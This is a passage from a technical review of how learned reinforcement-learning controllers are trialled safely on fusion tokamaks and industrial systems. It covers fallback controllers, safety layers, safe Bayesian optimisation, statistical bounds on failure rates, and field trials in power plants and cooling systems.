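The policy should no longer explore during the live trial. A policy with Gaussian noise should send only its mean action, as the one on TCV did, and an epsilon-greedy controller would need ε = 0. Adishchev and colleagues also used the mean action in all 1,024 simulated tests.

A policy with no random part always gives the same command for the same readings. If it does something unexpected, engineers can feed it the recorded readings and reproduce the command. Repeated discharges are also easier to compare, since any difference must come from the plasma or the equipment.

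However, the algorithm trained the policy with noise, so the training return included the noise's effects. If the noise was still large at the end of training, the policy rarely took an action close to its mean. The team therefore has to test the policy without noise if that is the version it intends to use. Degrave and colleagues monitored the mean-action policy's performance throughout training.

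Using the policy's mean action removes only deliberate exploration. If the plasma enters an unfamiliar state, the policy may still send a command that it never sent in training.

### Handing over a running plasma

The trial should begin with a discharge that operators already know how to run. Char and colleagues based theirs on discharge 164987 and copied most of the settings other than beam power and torque. If the result is unexpected, the team can compare it with this reference discharge. The machine may have changed since the reference was run, so it makes sense to repeat it under conventional control first.

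Degrave and colleagues' simulator does not model plasma formation, so a conventional controller has to start the plasma and hand over control at a set time. Each training episode began with the plasma state that the researchers had reconstructed from an earlier experiment at the planned handover time. Sonker and colleagues waited to hand over control until the plasma current had stopped rising, because their records covered only the steady phase.

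A fixed handover time makes the starting plasma more predictable but does not guarantee that it will be suitable. The control system could also check the current, position and other measurements, and hand over only if they are within the ranges used in training. For example, Subbotin and colleagues varied the initial coil currents by up to 100 amperes in training, so the conventional controller could stay in control if a current is outside that range.

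Another check is whether the wiring matches the policy. At DIII-D, a patch panel connects the coils to their power supplies, and operators sometimes rearrange it between discharges. Each of Subbotin and colleagues' policies works with only one arrangement, so a policy that performed well in the morning could be wrong for a discharge in the afternoon.

### Giving the policy more control

At first, the policy should command only some of the actuators. Char and colleagues let theirs adjust either the beam power or the torque, but not both in the same discharge. This limits what a bad policy can do and makes it easier to see which command caused a change. But the policy had learned to adjust both together, so holding one fixed created a situation absent from its training. A team should therefore test the policy in simulation with the same restriction.

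Subbotin and colleagues increased their policy's control gradually. The policy took over near the end of discharges run for other experiments, so a failure would not have spoiled the earlier measurements. In discharge 201381, DIII-D's conventional vertical controller, which acts 20,000 times a second, five times as often as the policy, stayed on to help. In discharge 201382, the researchers lengthened the policy's period of control from 0.5 to 3 s and switched off the vertical controller 3 s into the discharge. The quality of control did not change.

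Heating should come later because it can take the plasma outside the conditions used in training. With the first group of policies at DIII-D, the errors in shape and central position stayed below 2 cm when beta_N was below about 0.5 to 0.7, but they grew as beam heating raised the pressure. One of these policies had trained on a reference discharge with only short 2 MW beam pulses. It kept control of a plasma with a steady 7.5 MW of beam heating, but the larger errors lasted until the beams switched off.

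Before the heated discharge on TCV, Degrave and colleagues ran the same controller with the same targets but no heating. The controller performed similarly in both discharges during the period before heating began, which makes it more likely that later differences came from the heating. This is only a simple check of repeatability, since two similar discharges give little evidence of how often the policy would fail.

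### What a few clean discharges prove

Suppose a policy fails in a proportion p of discharges, and the discharges are independent. The probability of n discharges without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n.

| Discharges without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
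| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After ten discharges without a failure, the policy's true failure rate could still be about one in four. If one of the ten had failed, the upper bound on that rate would be 39%.

The significance of ten clean discharges in a row depends on the machine's usual disruption rate. In the EXL-50U campaign that Xing and colleagues describe, 38% of discharges disrupted. At that rate, a run of ten clean discharges would happen only 0.8% of the time, so it would suggest a real improvement. At a rate of 4%, which JET eventually got below, it would happen 66% of the time. A team would need 74 clean discharges in a row to show with 95% confidence that a new policy's disruption rate is below 4%.

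The learned controller on EXL-50U kept the plasma stable in more than ten discharges, but this result is not comparable with the 38% rate, which covers whole discharges, because the controller ran for only part of each one. Ten periods of 100 ms without a failure, the length that Xing and colleagues analysed, add up to only one second. If failures are equally likely at any moment, the upper bound on the failure rate is three per second, and a controller with that rate would lose control in 95% of one-second discharges.

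The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. Subbotin and colleagues collected errors from 11 DIII-D discharges with the same target shape, using the last 100 ms of each policy's control. They deliberately left out the period just after the handover, when the plasma may be changing most. The results cannot be used to estimate the chance of failure during that period or with another target shape.

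From a few discharges, a team can learn much more about typical accuracy than about rare failures, which may not appear at all. In most cases, the X-point was within about 0.4 cm of its target horizontally but only within about 4 cm vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to differences between the simulator and the real plasma. The team can look for the cause of such a consistent error and correct it before the next session.

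More simulations cannot replace the missing discharges, because a thousand simulated runs without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3% only for the simulated machine.

### Checks on inputs and commands

A policy can still fail often after several clean trials. A machine that cannot tolerate disruptions therefore needs protection before the policy first takes control, such as the fallback controller or interlock that Degrave and colleagues recommend.

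The simplest protection checks the policy's inputs and outputs. PACMAN checks for bad data, such as a temperature at or below zero, an outdated measurement or a plasma reconstruction that failed to converge. If an essential input has an error, the controller sends no command. PACMAN also keeps the commands for beams, microwaves, gas valves and some coils within fixed limits. More complex filters correct individual commands according to their predicted effect, which is especially useful if the policy is still learning.

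Rothstein and colleagues warn that sending no command can be more dangerous than sending a bad one, and they suggest that future versions of PACMAN could respond with a planned shutdown instead. PACMAN also sends nothing when two controllers make conflicting requests for the same actuator, a rule they consider naive. If one controller requests lower beam power to avoid an instability, that request is dropped along with the other.

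Limits on commands have a different weakness, since a series of permitted commands can still move the plasma into the wall.

### Fallback controllers and interlocks

A *fallback controller* takes over if the policy appears to be losing control of the plasma. It is usually simpler than the policy and has a longer record of safe operation. It has to act while the plasma is still recoverable.

Suppose the fallback controller can recover from a vertical displacement of up to 1 cm, and the system switches to it when the displacement reaches 0.5 cm. With TCV's highest growth rate of 1,400 per second, a switch that takes 0.3 ms lets the displacement grow to 0.76 cm. If the switch takes 0.6 ms, the displacement reaches 1.16 cm and the fallback controller fails. In the less elongated plasma, with a growth rate of 150 per second, the displacement would reach only 0.55 cm in the same 0.6 ms.

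Lowering the threshold gives the fallback controller more time but causes more false alarms. Suppose the threshold is four standard deviations of the measurement noise. Noise exceeds it in either direction about 0.006% of the time, so a system that checks 10,000 times a second would switch unnecessarily about once every 1.6 seconds. Requiring three such readings in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if the errors were independent, but it would delay the switch by 0.2 ms.

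The fallback controller also has to work from whatever state the policy leaves the plasma in. If the policy has moved the plasma far from the reference, a conventional controller may fail even if it takes over quickly. This is another reason to begin with a familiar plasma and to test the switch in simulation from many points in the discharge.

When the machine crosses a limit, an interlock can turn off the heating or end the discharge. Subbotin and colleagues propose a stricter rule for power plants, in which the protection system would treat any state outside the policy's training range as a failure. This could be practical because a power plant will operate in a limited range of conditions. On a research machine, the rule would stop some discharges unnecessarily, such as the one in which their own policy handled much more heating than its reference discharge had. It would also miss changes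 in anything the live sensors do not measure.

If the fallback controller and the interlock both fail, the remaining option is disruption mitigation, which reduces the damage but does not save the discharge.

Suppose a policy loses control in 10% of discharges, the fallback controller recovers 90% of these cases, and mitigation works in 95% of the remaining disruptions. Then 1% of discharges disrupt, and one discharge in 2,000 has an unmitigated disruption. These figures match the 1% disruption rate and the frequency of unmitigated thermal quenches that Lehnen proposed for ITER. But after ten clean trials, the policy's failure rate could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, 2.6% of discharges would disrupt, and about one in 770 would have an unmitigated disruption.

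The calculation assumes that the protective systems fail independently. If the policy, the fallback controller and the interlock all use the same magnetic sensors, one faulty sensor could give all three a wrong reading. At least one of them should therefore rely on separate measurements.

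## Letting the controller learn on the machine within limits

The policies on TCV and DIII-D stopped learning before they controlled a real plasma. The main alternative is to let a policy keep exploring on the machine while another program blocks or alters dangerous actions. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) argues that real environments rarely match a simulator's assumptions, and that a policy that learns on the machine can close the gap and keep adapting as conditions change. But the protecting program has to recognise a dangerous action before anyone has tried it.

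### Safety layers

A *safety layer* sits between the policy and the machine and changes a command only if it would break a limit. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed one with robots and data-centre cooling in mind. It predicts a safety signal c, such as a temperature, one step ahead:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here g(s) is the output of a small neural network and describes how strongly each part of the action a affects the signal. If the policy proposes the action μ(s) and the limit is C, the layer calculates

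λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)·μ(s) − C) / (g(s)·g(s)))

and sends the action a* = μ(s) − λg(s). This is the closest action to the proposal that keeps the prediction within the limit, provided that no more than one limit matters at a time.

Suppose the water in the tank is at 93 °C, the limit is 95 °C and full power (a = 1) adds 4 °C in a minute. Full power would bring the water to 97 °C, so λ = (93 + 4 − 95)/16 = 0.125 and a* = 1 − 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. The layer sends half power, and the water reaches exactly 95 °C.

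A one-step prediction misses delayed effects. In the earlier example, a minute of full power brought the water from 58 to 60 °C, but the hot element then heated it to 63 °C. With a limit of 61 °C, the layer would allow full power, and a minute later it could no longer keep the water below the limit. Engineers therefore have to set C below the real limit. In one of Dalal and colleagues' simulated tasks, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1, and the layer began correcting its motion at 0.1 and 0.9.

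With this slack, the policy never broke a limit in ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks. With penalties in the reward instead, a significant share of episodes ended in violations. The result did not fully carry over to other tasks. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, tested the safety layer on four simulated machines, and it matched their own method only on a drone.

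Dalal and colleagues limit their claim to systems whose actions have fairly short-term consequences. A tokamak coil fits this description badly, because one voltage command barely changes the coil's current. For a single action, the correction is the predicted excess divided by g, the predicted effect of one unit of action. If full voltage moves the plasma 0.01 mm in one step and the predicted excess is 0.1 mm, the formula gives a correction of ten times full voltage.

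The layer also needs data collected before the policy starts. Dalal and colleagues trained g on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending each episode at a time limit or a violation. On a real plant they would use existing logs, but not every log is suitable. When they held one random action for each whole episode, the network predicted the safety signal more accurately, but the layer protected the machine less well. Operators often hold a command constant for long periods, so a low prediction error on their logs could be a misleading sign of how well the layer will protect the plant.

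### Trying only settings with an acceptable worst case

Sometimes the learning program only has to tune a few settings of an existing controller. *Bayesian optimisation* suits this task because it needs few trials. It usually uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each untried setting x a predicted result μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near settings already tried.

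Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, explain how to make the search cautious. If h is the lowest acceptable result, the program may try x only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

where β sets the degree of caution. Suppose a controller scores 80 with a gain of 2, the lowest acceptable score is 60 and β = 2. For a gain of 3 the model predicts 75 with a standard deviation of 5, so the lower bound is 65 and the program may try it. For a gain of 4 it predicts 72 with a standard deviation of 10, and the bound of 52 rules it out. If the trial at 3 then scores 78, the prediction for 4 might become 76 with a standard deviation of 6. The bound rises to 64, and the *safe set* now includes a gain of 4.

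SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, starts from settings that engineers know to be safe. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), it looks at settings that might beat the current best or enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the most uncertain result. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) adds separate safety limits and reports experiments on a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft. Such methods are safe and very efficient on real systems, according to As and colleagues, but only for controllers with a few parameters, such as PID loops. A policy network like TCV's is far too large for them.

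The safety guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt-type algorithms replaced the theoretically justified β, which sets the width of the confidence bounds, with a convenient value, usually 2. In their numerical experiments, this could make the bounds significantly wrong even for fairly easy functions. Calculating a valid β requires an upper limit on a norm that measures how complicated the unknown function is, and they know of no way to derive that limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

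Their alternative uses a *Lipschitz bound*, L, which is the most that the result can change per unit of change in the setting. If a trial at x₁ gave the result y₁ with a measurement error of at most E, the result at x is at least

y₁ − E − L|x − x₁|

With y₁ = 80 at a gain of 2, E = 3 and L = 10, the program may raise the gain to 3.7 before this bound falls below 60. If the true value of L is 20, the score at 3.7 could be as low as 43. Fiedler and colleagues suggest obtaining L from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. They tested the method only on numerical examples.

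Any such bound is hard to use for a plasma near a stability limit. On TCV, a small gap error caused a tenfold rise in growth rate. With L large enough to allow for jumps like that, the program could hardly move away from its starting point.

### Keeping a way back

A plasma can be supercritical while it is still within every limit, so some methods check whether the machine can still return to safety.

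A *control barrier function*, b(s), is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A common rule for controllers that act in steps permits an action only if

b(s′) ≥ (1 − α)b(s)

with α between 0 and 1. For the tank, let b be 95 minus the temperature and α = 0.2. At 85 °C, b is 10 and has to stay at or above 8, so the water may warm by up to 2 °C in the next step. At 94 °C it may warm by only 0.2 °C.

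The rule works only if some available action always satisfies it. If the element is very hot, the water may warm by more than 0.2 °C even with the heater off. A better b would be 95 minus the highest temperature the water would reach if the heater switched off now, and calculating this requires a model of the stored heat. For a plasma, b should reach zero where the coils can no longer bring the plasma back, well before it touches the wall. Gronauer and colleagues cite work that learns barrier functions from expert demonstrations. They also cite a method that learned the barrier, model and policy together without violations, but only on machines with very few state variables.

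*Predictive safety certification* avoids the need for a barrier function by planning ahead at every step. Given the policy's proposal u, it looks for actions v₀, …, v_{N−1} that

minimise ‖u − v₀‖²

subject to z₀ = the present state, z_{k+1} = f(z_k, v_k), every state z_k and action v_k within its limits, and z_N in the *terminal set*

where f is a model of the machine. The terminal set contains states in which a known backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The machine carries out only v₀, and the program then plans again. If it cannot find a plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, which still ends in the terminal set.

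The earlier gas turbine example from Hans and colleagues shows why the terminal set matters. The third step was fatal even though the controller cut the fuel at every step. A program that checked only the next two steps would find no violation. With a terminal set, it would reject the plan because no backup controller can save the turbine from the plan's final state.

All of this assumes the model is right. Gronauer and colleagues use an ensemble of five neural networks, each of which predicts a sequence of regions that should contain the machine's future states. An action passes only if all five sequences stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. The terminal set starts small and grows as the policy gathers data, so exploration spreads outwards from familiar states.

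In tests on a simulated pendulum, cart-pole, two-joint arm and drone, the method broke limits much less often than the other methods, but it still broke them. Adding a rough physics model, with parameters 20% off, cut violations by about a factor of ten overall, with none for the pendulum and almost none for the drone. In most tasks the program failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case for the arm it failed in about 39%. After N failures in a row, when the previous plan has run out, the program treats the limits as penalties, and the guarantee no longer holds.

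Computing time is another obstacle because it grows with the cube of the planning horizon, so planning twice as far ahead takes about eight times as long. Gronauer and colleagues kept their networks to at most 20 neurons per layer and left tests on a real robot to future work. In their pendulum tests, they planned five to nine steps ahead. At TCV's control rate, nine steps last 0.9 ms, and the coil currents barely change in that time. The program would need to plan much further ahead within 50 microseconds.

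### ActSafe

A filter protects the machine, but it does not help identify which other states the policy could safely visit. According to As and colleagues, filtering can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. ActSafe explores deliberately to enlarge the set of policies known to be safe.

After each episode it updates a set of plausible dynamics models, Q. It then considers only policies π that satisfy

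max over f in Q of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

where J_c is the expected total cost of an episode if the machine behaves like model f, and d is the limit. If five models predict costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 for a policy and d is 5, the average of 4.2 is acceptable but the policy fails the test. Among the policies that pass, the program first runs those that visit states where its predictions are most uncertain. The new data narrow the range of plausible models, so more policies pass. After a fixed number of episodes, the program switches to maximising the reward.

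A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with a probability the designer can choose, every policy the program runs meets the limit. But the limit applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can exceed it, as with a constrained objective. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, at least one policy known to be safe, and a bound on the same kind of norm that Fiedler and colleagues say engineers cannot determine.

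All the experiments were simulations. With Gaussian-process models, the cautious version of the program explored a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes without breaking any limits. A version that planned with the average prediction broke the limits but earned a somewhat higher reward. For robots that navigate from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. ActSafe broke limits far less often than the methods they compared it with, but it still broke some.

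The camera experiments began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which violations did not count. As and colleagues explain that keeping a randomly initialised network safe is impractical without prior knowledge, and they compare this warm-up to collecting data under supervision. It made up less than 5% of the total data. On TCV, an untrained policy that loses the plasma after 5 ms would need 4,000 discharges to collect 200,000 steps.

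### Is the preparation an offline phase?

All of these methods start with some knowledge of the machine. Acquiring that knowledge counts as an offline phase only if doing so requires training something.

| Method | Needed in advance | Training before live learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | Varied data on how actions change each safety signal | Yes, for the prediction network |
| Gaussian-process safe set | A safe starting setting and a bound on the unknown function | Not if engineers supply both |
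| Barrier function | A function b and a model that predicts it | Only if either is learned |
| Ensemble certification | A safe backup controller and its data | Yes, for the ensemble and the first policy |
| ActSafe | A safe starting policy and a calibrated model | Usually |

The quadrotor experiments come closest to skipping the offline phase. Engineers started with a controller that could already fly the quadrotor and let the optimiser adjust a few of its parameters. A tokamak team could do the same with a PID loop, and if the team could justify the bound, it would not need a simulator or an archive.

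A neural network that replaces the whole control system, however, benefits from a larger offline phase, which lets it start with a wider range of safe behaviour. Gronauer and colleagues trained their ensemble and first policy on 8,000 samples from a simple backup controller, which would take less than three minutes to collect at 50 samples a second. TCV's conventional controller produces that many in 0.8 seconds, but those samples would cover only plasmas that it already holds steady. The policy would have to discover everything else on the machine.

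ActSafe's warm-up can run in a simulator, which makes it an offline phase. If it runs on the machine, the policy explores without protection when it has had the least training. The ActSafe paper suggests taking the starting policies from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. For large policies, restricted live learning therefore follows an offline phase rather than replacing it.

### Learning between discharges

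On a tokamak, learning can take place more slowly, between discharges. The settings stay fixed during each discharge, and afterwards an optimiser uses the result to propose settings for the next one. People then have minutes to review the proposal, whereas a filter on a magnetic controller must check each command within microseconds.

The Optometrist algorithm, published in 2017, gives people the largest role. Tri Alpha Energy, a fusion company, used it on C-2U, a machine that confines plasma differently from a tokamak. The team first reduced more than a thousand adjustable parameters to fewer than 30. The computer then proposed random changes to a reference discharge, and after each trial a physicist judged whether the new plasma was better, worse or about the same. The new discharge became the reference unless the physicist judged it worse. Over seven days and 150 discharges, the team found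 settings at which, for the first time on that machine, the plasma briefly gained more energy than it lost.

The physicist could reject a result that looked good but risked damaging the equipment. However, the physicist judged the result only after the discharge, and the algorithm's developers acknowledged that a dangerous combination of settings might become apparent only when the machine ran it.

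Mehta, Barr and colleagues (2024), in *Automated experimental design of safe rampdowns via probabilistic machine learning*, used an optimiser to design the final phase of DIII-D discharges. Each design had nine numbers: a delay, a rate and a duration for lowering each of the plasma current, beam power and elongation. The existing feedback controllers carried out the plan. The optimiser tried to minimise

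C = (I/(aB))² + W + |q₀ − q_min|

where I is the plasma current in megaamperes when the plasma disrupts, a its minor radius in metres, B the magnetic field in tesla and W the remaining energy in megajoules. The last term compares the safety factor near the edge at the start of the rampdown with its lowest later value.

Mehta and colleagues included that last term to steer the optimiser towards stable plasmas, but it can also work against the main goal. With a = 0.5 m and B = 2 T, lowering the final current from 0.5 to 0.2 MA reduces the cost by 0.21. If lowering the current also makes the safety factor fall by a further 0.3, the optimiser selects the higher current.

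The team first fitted models offline to DIII-D discharges from 2004 to April 2022. They then ran the best predicted design several times, explored other designs in a few dozen trials, and ran the best design according to the updated model. Most learning projects on tokamaks cannot run so many trials. This one could because it used the ends of other teams' discharges, after those teams had collected their main data.

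The average current at disruption was 2.5 times lower than the DIII-D average, though the comparison is imperfect because the team could not control the plasma's condition at the start of each rampdown. The final design also did better than the first, which was based only on old records, so the live trials apparently added information that those records lacked.

### Correcting an old model with new discharges

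Bayesian optimisation can also correct a model that has become outdated. In *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) wanted to delay tearing instabilities on DIII-D by choosing where to aim the microwave heating and how widely to spread it. A neural network trained on discharges from 2010 to 2019 predicted the time until tearing. Retraining it between discharges was impractical because the team had only a few minutes and very little new data, so they left the network unchanged and used a Gaussian process to learn its errors.

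After one new discharge, the corrected prediction for a setting x is

μ(x) = t̂(x) + [k(x, x₁)/(k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)]Δ₁

where t̂ is the network's prediction, x₁ the setting just tried, Δ₁ the network's error there, σ² the variance of the noise and k a measure of how similar two settings are. Suppose the network predicted 3 s of stable plasma and tearing began after 2 s, so Δ₁ = −1. Let k(x₁, x₁) be 1 and σ² be 0.25. For a similar setting with k = 0.8, a prediction of 3.2 s falls to 2.56 s. For a very different one with k = 0.1, a prediction of 2.8 s falls only to 2.72 s, and that setting now looks better.

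The optimiser then chose the setting with the highest μ(x) + ασ(x), where σ(x) is the uncertainty of the corrected prediction. This is nearly the opposite of the rule for a safe set. Suppose one setting is predicted to last 3 s with a standard deviation of 0.3 s, and another 2.8 s with a standard deviation of 1 s. With α = 1, the optimiser tries the second because it might last 3.8 s. A safe-set method with β = 2 and a minimum of 2 s would exclude it because it might last only 0.8 s. In this experiment, protection came from DIII-D's ability to survive failures and from the conventional control of everything except the microwaves.

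In a two-hour session, four of eight discharges avoided tearing, compared with 14 of 61 (23%) earlier discharges with similar settings and heating chosen by hand. With a true rate of 23%, at least four of eight discharges would succeed about 9% of the time, and Sonker and colleagues agree that eight discharges are too few for statistical significance. There was also no clear sign of learning during the session, as two of the first four discharges and two of the last four succeeded. Better evidence comes from a replay of 281 historical discharges, in which the optimiser found stable settings much more reliably than the unchanged network did.

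*Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs* (2026) gives the same DIII-D problem to a language model, along with background on tearing and the target beta_N. The only goal in the task description is to find the setting with the longest time before tearing, so any limit on risk would have to come from the operators or the choice of candidates.

### Drift as an argument for and against

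The best argument for live learning is that the machine changes. Sonker and colleagues list wall repairs, failed beams, missing gyrotrons, and impurities left in the vessel by earlier experiments. An archive cannot contain the current wall conditions, and domain randomisation over every possible condition would reduce accuracy. A few new discharges can correct errors caused by these changes, even if they cannot train a controller from scratch.

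Changes in the machine weaken the safety guarantees. Safe-set methods usually assume that the relationship between settings and results stays fixed, so a setting once found safe remains safe. ActSafe assumes that the machine follows one unknown but constant model. If the walls release gas or a power supply becomes slower, the program may rely on old data that no longer apply.

Sonker and colleagues gave old data less weight in their historical replay by adding time to the Gaussian process, but this helped only marginally. They suggest that many changes are abrupt, since an upgrade or an experiment with impurities can alter the machine from one discharge to the next. A team could repeat a known discharge after each such change and shrink the safe set if the result differs, though this would take some machine time.

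Continued learning also makes the test results harder to use, as it did with the retrained rampdown plans on TCV. A team can limit this problem by letting an optimiser adjust a few slow settings between discharges while the fast magnetic controller stays fixed. The optimiser then cannot introduce a new fault into the fast controller, which has only milliseconds to recover.

Even limited learning on the machine depends on how many disruptions it can tolerate. Mehta and colleagues report that ITER's designers assumed 3,000 major disruptions over the machine's lifetime, or 10% of full-performance discharges. Thirty exploratory rampdowns that all ended in major disruptions would use 1% of that allowance. But Lehnen proposed a far stricter operating target of about 1% of discharges. Thirty disruptions would meet that target only if they were spread over about 3,000 discharges, with none from any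 other cause.

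## Power plants, cooling systems, balloons and robots

Most industrial equipment is slower than a plasma and easier to repair than ITER, so its owners might be more willing to let a controller explore. Some were, but others still trained the whole policy offline, sometimes for reasons mostly unrelated to danger.

### Coal-fired power plants

A coal-fired plant grinds coal to powder and burns it in a stream of air to make steam for a turbine. Operators adjust dozens of valves and fans to burn the coal as completely as possible. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most modern plants already reach a combustion efficiency of 90 to 94%. A 0.5% improvement in a 600-megawatt unit would still save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

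The DeepThermal team ruled out learning on the plant because a bad policy could be disastrous. They also considered an accurate physics simulator impossible, since the plant is very complex and some parts are too hot for sensors to measure fully. But plants keep long records, and the team trained on one to two years of them. They left out very old data because equipment wears out and changes, the same problem that Sonker and colleagues had with DIII-D's archive. After processing, the data typically consisted of one to two million records spaced 20 to 30 seconds apart, each with 30 to 50 actions.

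The team fitted a dynamics model with linked parts for grinding, burning and steam. The policy then trained on both real records and steps simulated by this model, but the training program checked every simulated step before using it.

One check measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in its input. The program adds small random errors to the input several times, calculates the variance of the predictions, and discards the step if the variance is above a threshold. For example, the step may pass if tiny changes to the valve positions move the predicted efficiency between 92.9% and 93.1%, but if the prediction moves between 90% and 95%, it is probably useless.

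The other check uses a separate network to estimate how common such a state and action are in the records. If this density p is below a threshold l, the program lowers the reward r to

r / (1 + κ(l − p))

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 0.5 and a density 2 units below the threshold, the reward halves. (This works only if rewards are positive, as they are in DeepThermal. Dividing a negative reward would make an unfamiliar action look better.) Steps in well-covered regions keep their full reward, so the policy can still improve on what operators did there.

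Both thresholds need tuning. In tests on a simulated running robot, a permissive sensitivity threshold worked better with varied data, and a strict one with data from a single mediocre policy. An engineer with only plant records would have to guess which case applies.

The reward gave 80% of its weight to efficiency and 20% to reducing nitrogen oxides. A separate critic estimated the penalty for breaking limits on quantities such as load, temperature and furnace pressure, and the algorithm adjusted the penalty's weight during training. In the live trials, the policy recommended settings and human operators made the changes.

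Zhan and colleagues describe three of these trials at a power station in Nanning, in southern China. Within about an hour, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52% at a load of 270 megawatts, 0.31% at 290 and 0.48% at 310. Nitrogen oxides stayed roughly stable. Unburnt carbon in the ash, oxygen in the exhaust and exhaust temperature all fell, which supports the claim that combustion improved.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because each figure compares the highest efficiency in the trial with the starting value. Efficiency fluctuates anyway, so the peak would usually be above the start even if the recommendations had no effect. If the fluctuations had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.23 points above the average. The trials lasted 1 to 1.5 hours and had no comparison period under normal operation. The team says four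 large plants in China have deployed DeepThermal, but the detailed live results come only from Nanning.

### Three hours of random exploration in a data centre

Google let a controller explore in a working data centre. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a server floor with dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a cold-water valve. The controller had to keep the air temperature and pressure between the server racks close to their targets at the lowest cost. Overheating can slow or damage the servers.

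The controller began with a model that predicted no change whatever it did. For three hours, it then changed every fan and valve at random:

u(t + 1) = u(t) + v, kept between u_min and u_max

where u is the fan speed or valve opening and v is a random number between −Δ and Δ. Past operation determined the permitted range. The limit Δ on each change protected the hardware, since large, sudden changes can wear it out.

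This random walk moves valves further than independent noise around a fixed setting would. If Δ is 2% of the full range, independent noise of that size never moves a valve more than 2% from its setting, but the walk typically moves it about 5% in ten minutes and 13% in an hour, unless it reaches a limit. The effects are therefore large enough to measure, even though each step is small. The units also moved independently, so when some supplied less cooling, others usually supplied more.

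With one step every 30 seconds, three hours gave only 360 steps per unit. That was enough because the model was linear, each sensor depended only on nearby units, and similar parts of the floor shared the same parameters. After exploring, the controller used the model to plan ahead, carried out the first action and planned again 30 seconds later.

Lazic and colleagues then compared controllers whose models came from different data. Each ran for about a day. The costs below cover only periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets:

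| Data used to fit the model | Average cost of control |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| 1 week of records from conventional PID controllers | 117.9 |
| 3 hours under a controller that always took its best-rated action | 140.4 |

The records contained 56 times as much data as the exploration but produced a worse controller. The PID loops had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model could learn this relationship without learning what the valves did.

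The new controller also cost 6% less in power and water than the PID loops when both had the same temperature targets, and about 9% less when it controlled the air at the racks directly. The PID loops did better when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, and the comparison was between single days and one week. Lazic and colleagues therefore call the 9% a potential saving that needs longer tests.

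### Learning every day in two commercial buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let a controller explore for much longer. They worked with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, on the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The chillers produce cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes, the controller chose settings such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps.

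It started with less than a year of records from the existing rule-based controller. That controller rarely changed many of the settings, so the model learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's demand and ignored the settings. Its prediction error was low, but it was useless for choosing them.

To detect this fault, the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. One test took a recorded moment with two chillers running, changed the number of chillers to one, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed by a sensible amount. Choosing the model's inputs more carefully helped, but the model still did not learn how the condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from the new controller's own operation, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

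At each step, the program considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the fixed limits on commands. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 safety or comfort measurements for each combination. The program rejected a combination unless

μ + σ ≤ limit

for every measurement with an upper limit, where μ is the average prediction and σ is the standard deviation across the networks. If the water has to stay below 7 °C, a prediction of 6.8 °C with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C passes, but 6.6 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C does not.

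In 95% of steps, the controller chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy plus σ, the prediction's standard deviation. In the other 5%, or about 14 of the 288 steps in a day, it explored, favouring combinations with low predicted energy minus σ. Suppose setting A is predicted to use 500 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 5, and setting B 505 with a standard deviation of 20. The controller normally chooses A (505 against 525), but when exploring it favours B (485 against 495), because B might be much better. This is epsilon-greedy exploration, except that the controller removes actions it predicts to be unsafe and explores promising actions in preference to completely random ones.

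The program retrained its networks every day. If it broke a limit by too much or found no acceptable settings, the old controller took over. Staff could also switch back to the old controller by hand. Simple rules determined how many chillers ran, because each chiller had to stay on or off for at least two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the old and new controllers for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. This is a much stronger test than the before-and-after comparison at Nanning. The new controller saved 9% of the energy on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building, and broke limits about as often as the old one. The savings grew during the trial, but software fixes and cooler weather may explain the growth just as well as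 learning does.

This controller first trained offline, then explored and learned in both buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes only the offline stage, which it says was used because exploring a live building is expensive and unsafe. The survey correctly counts the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

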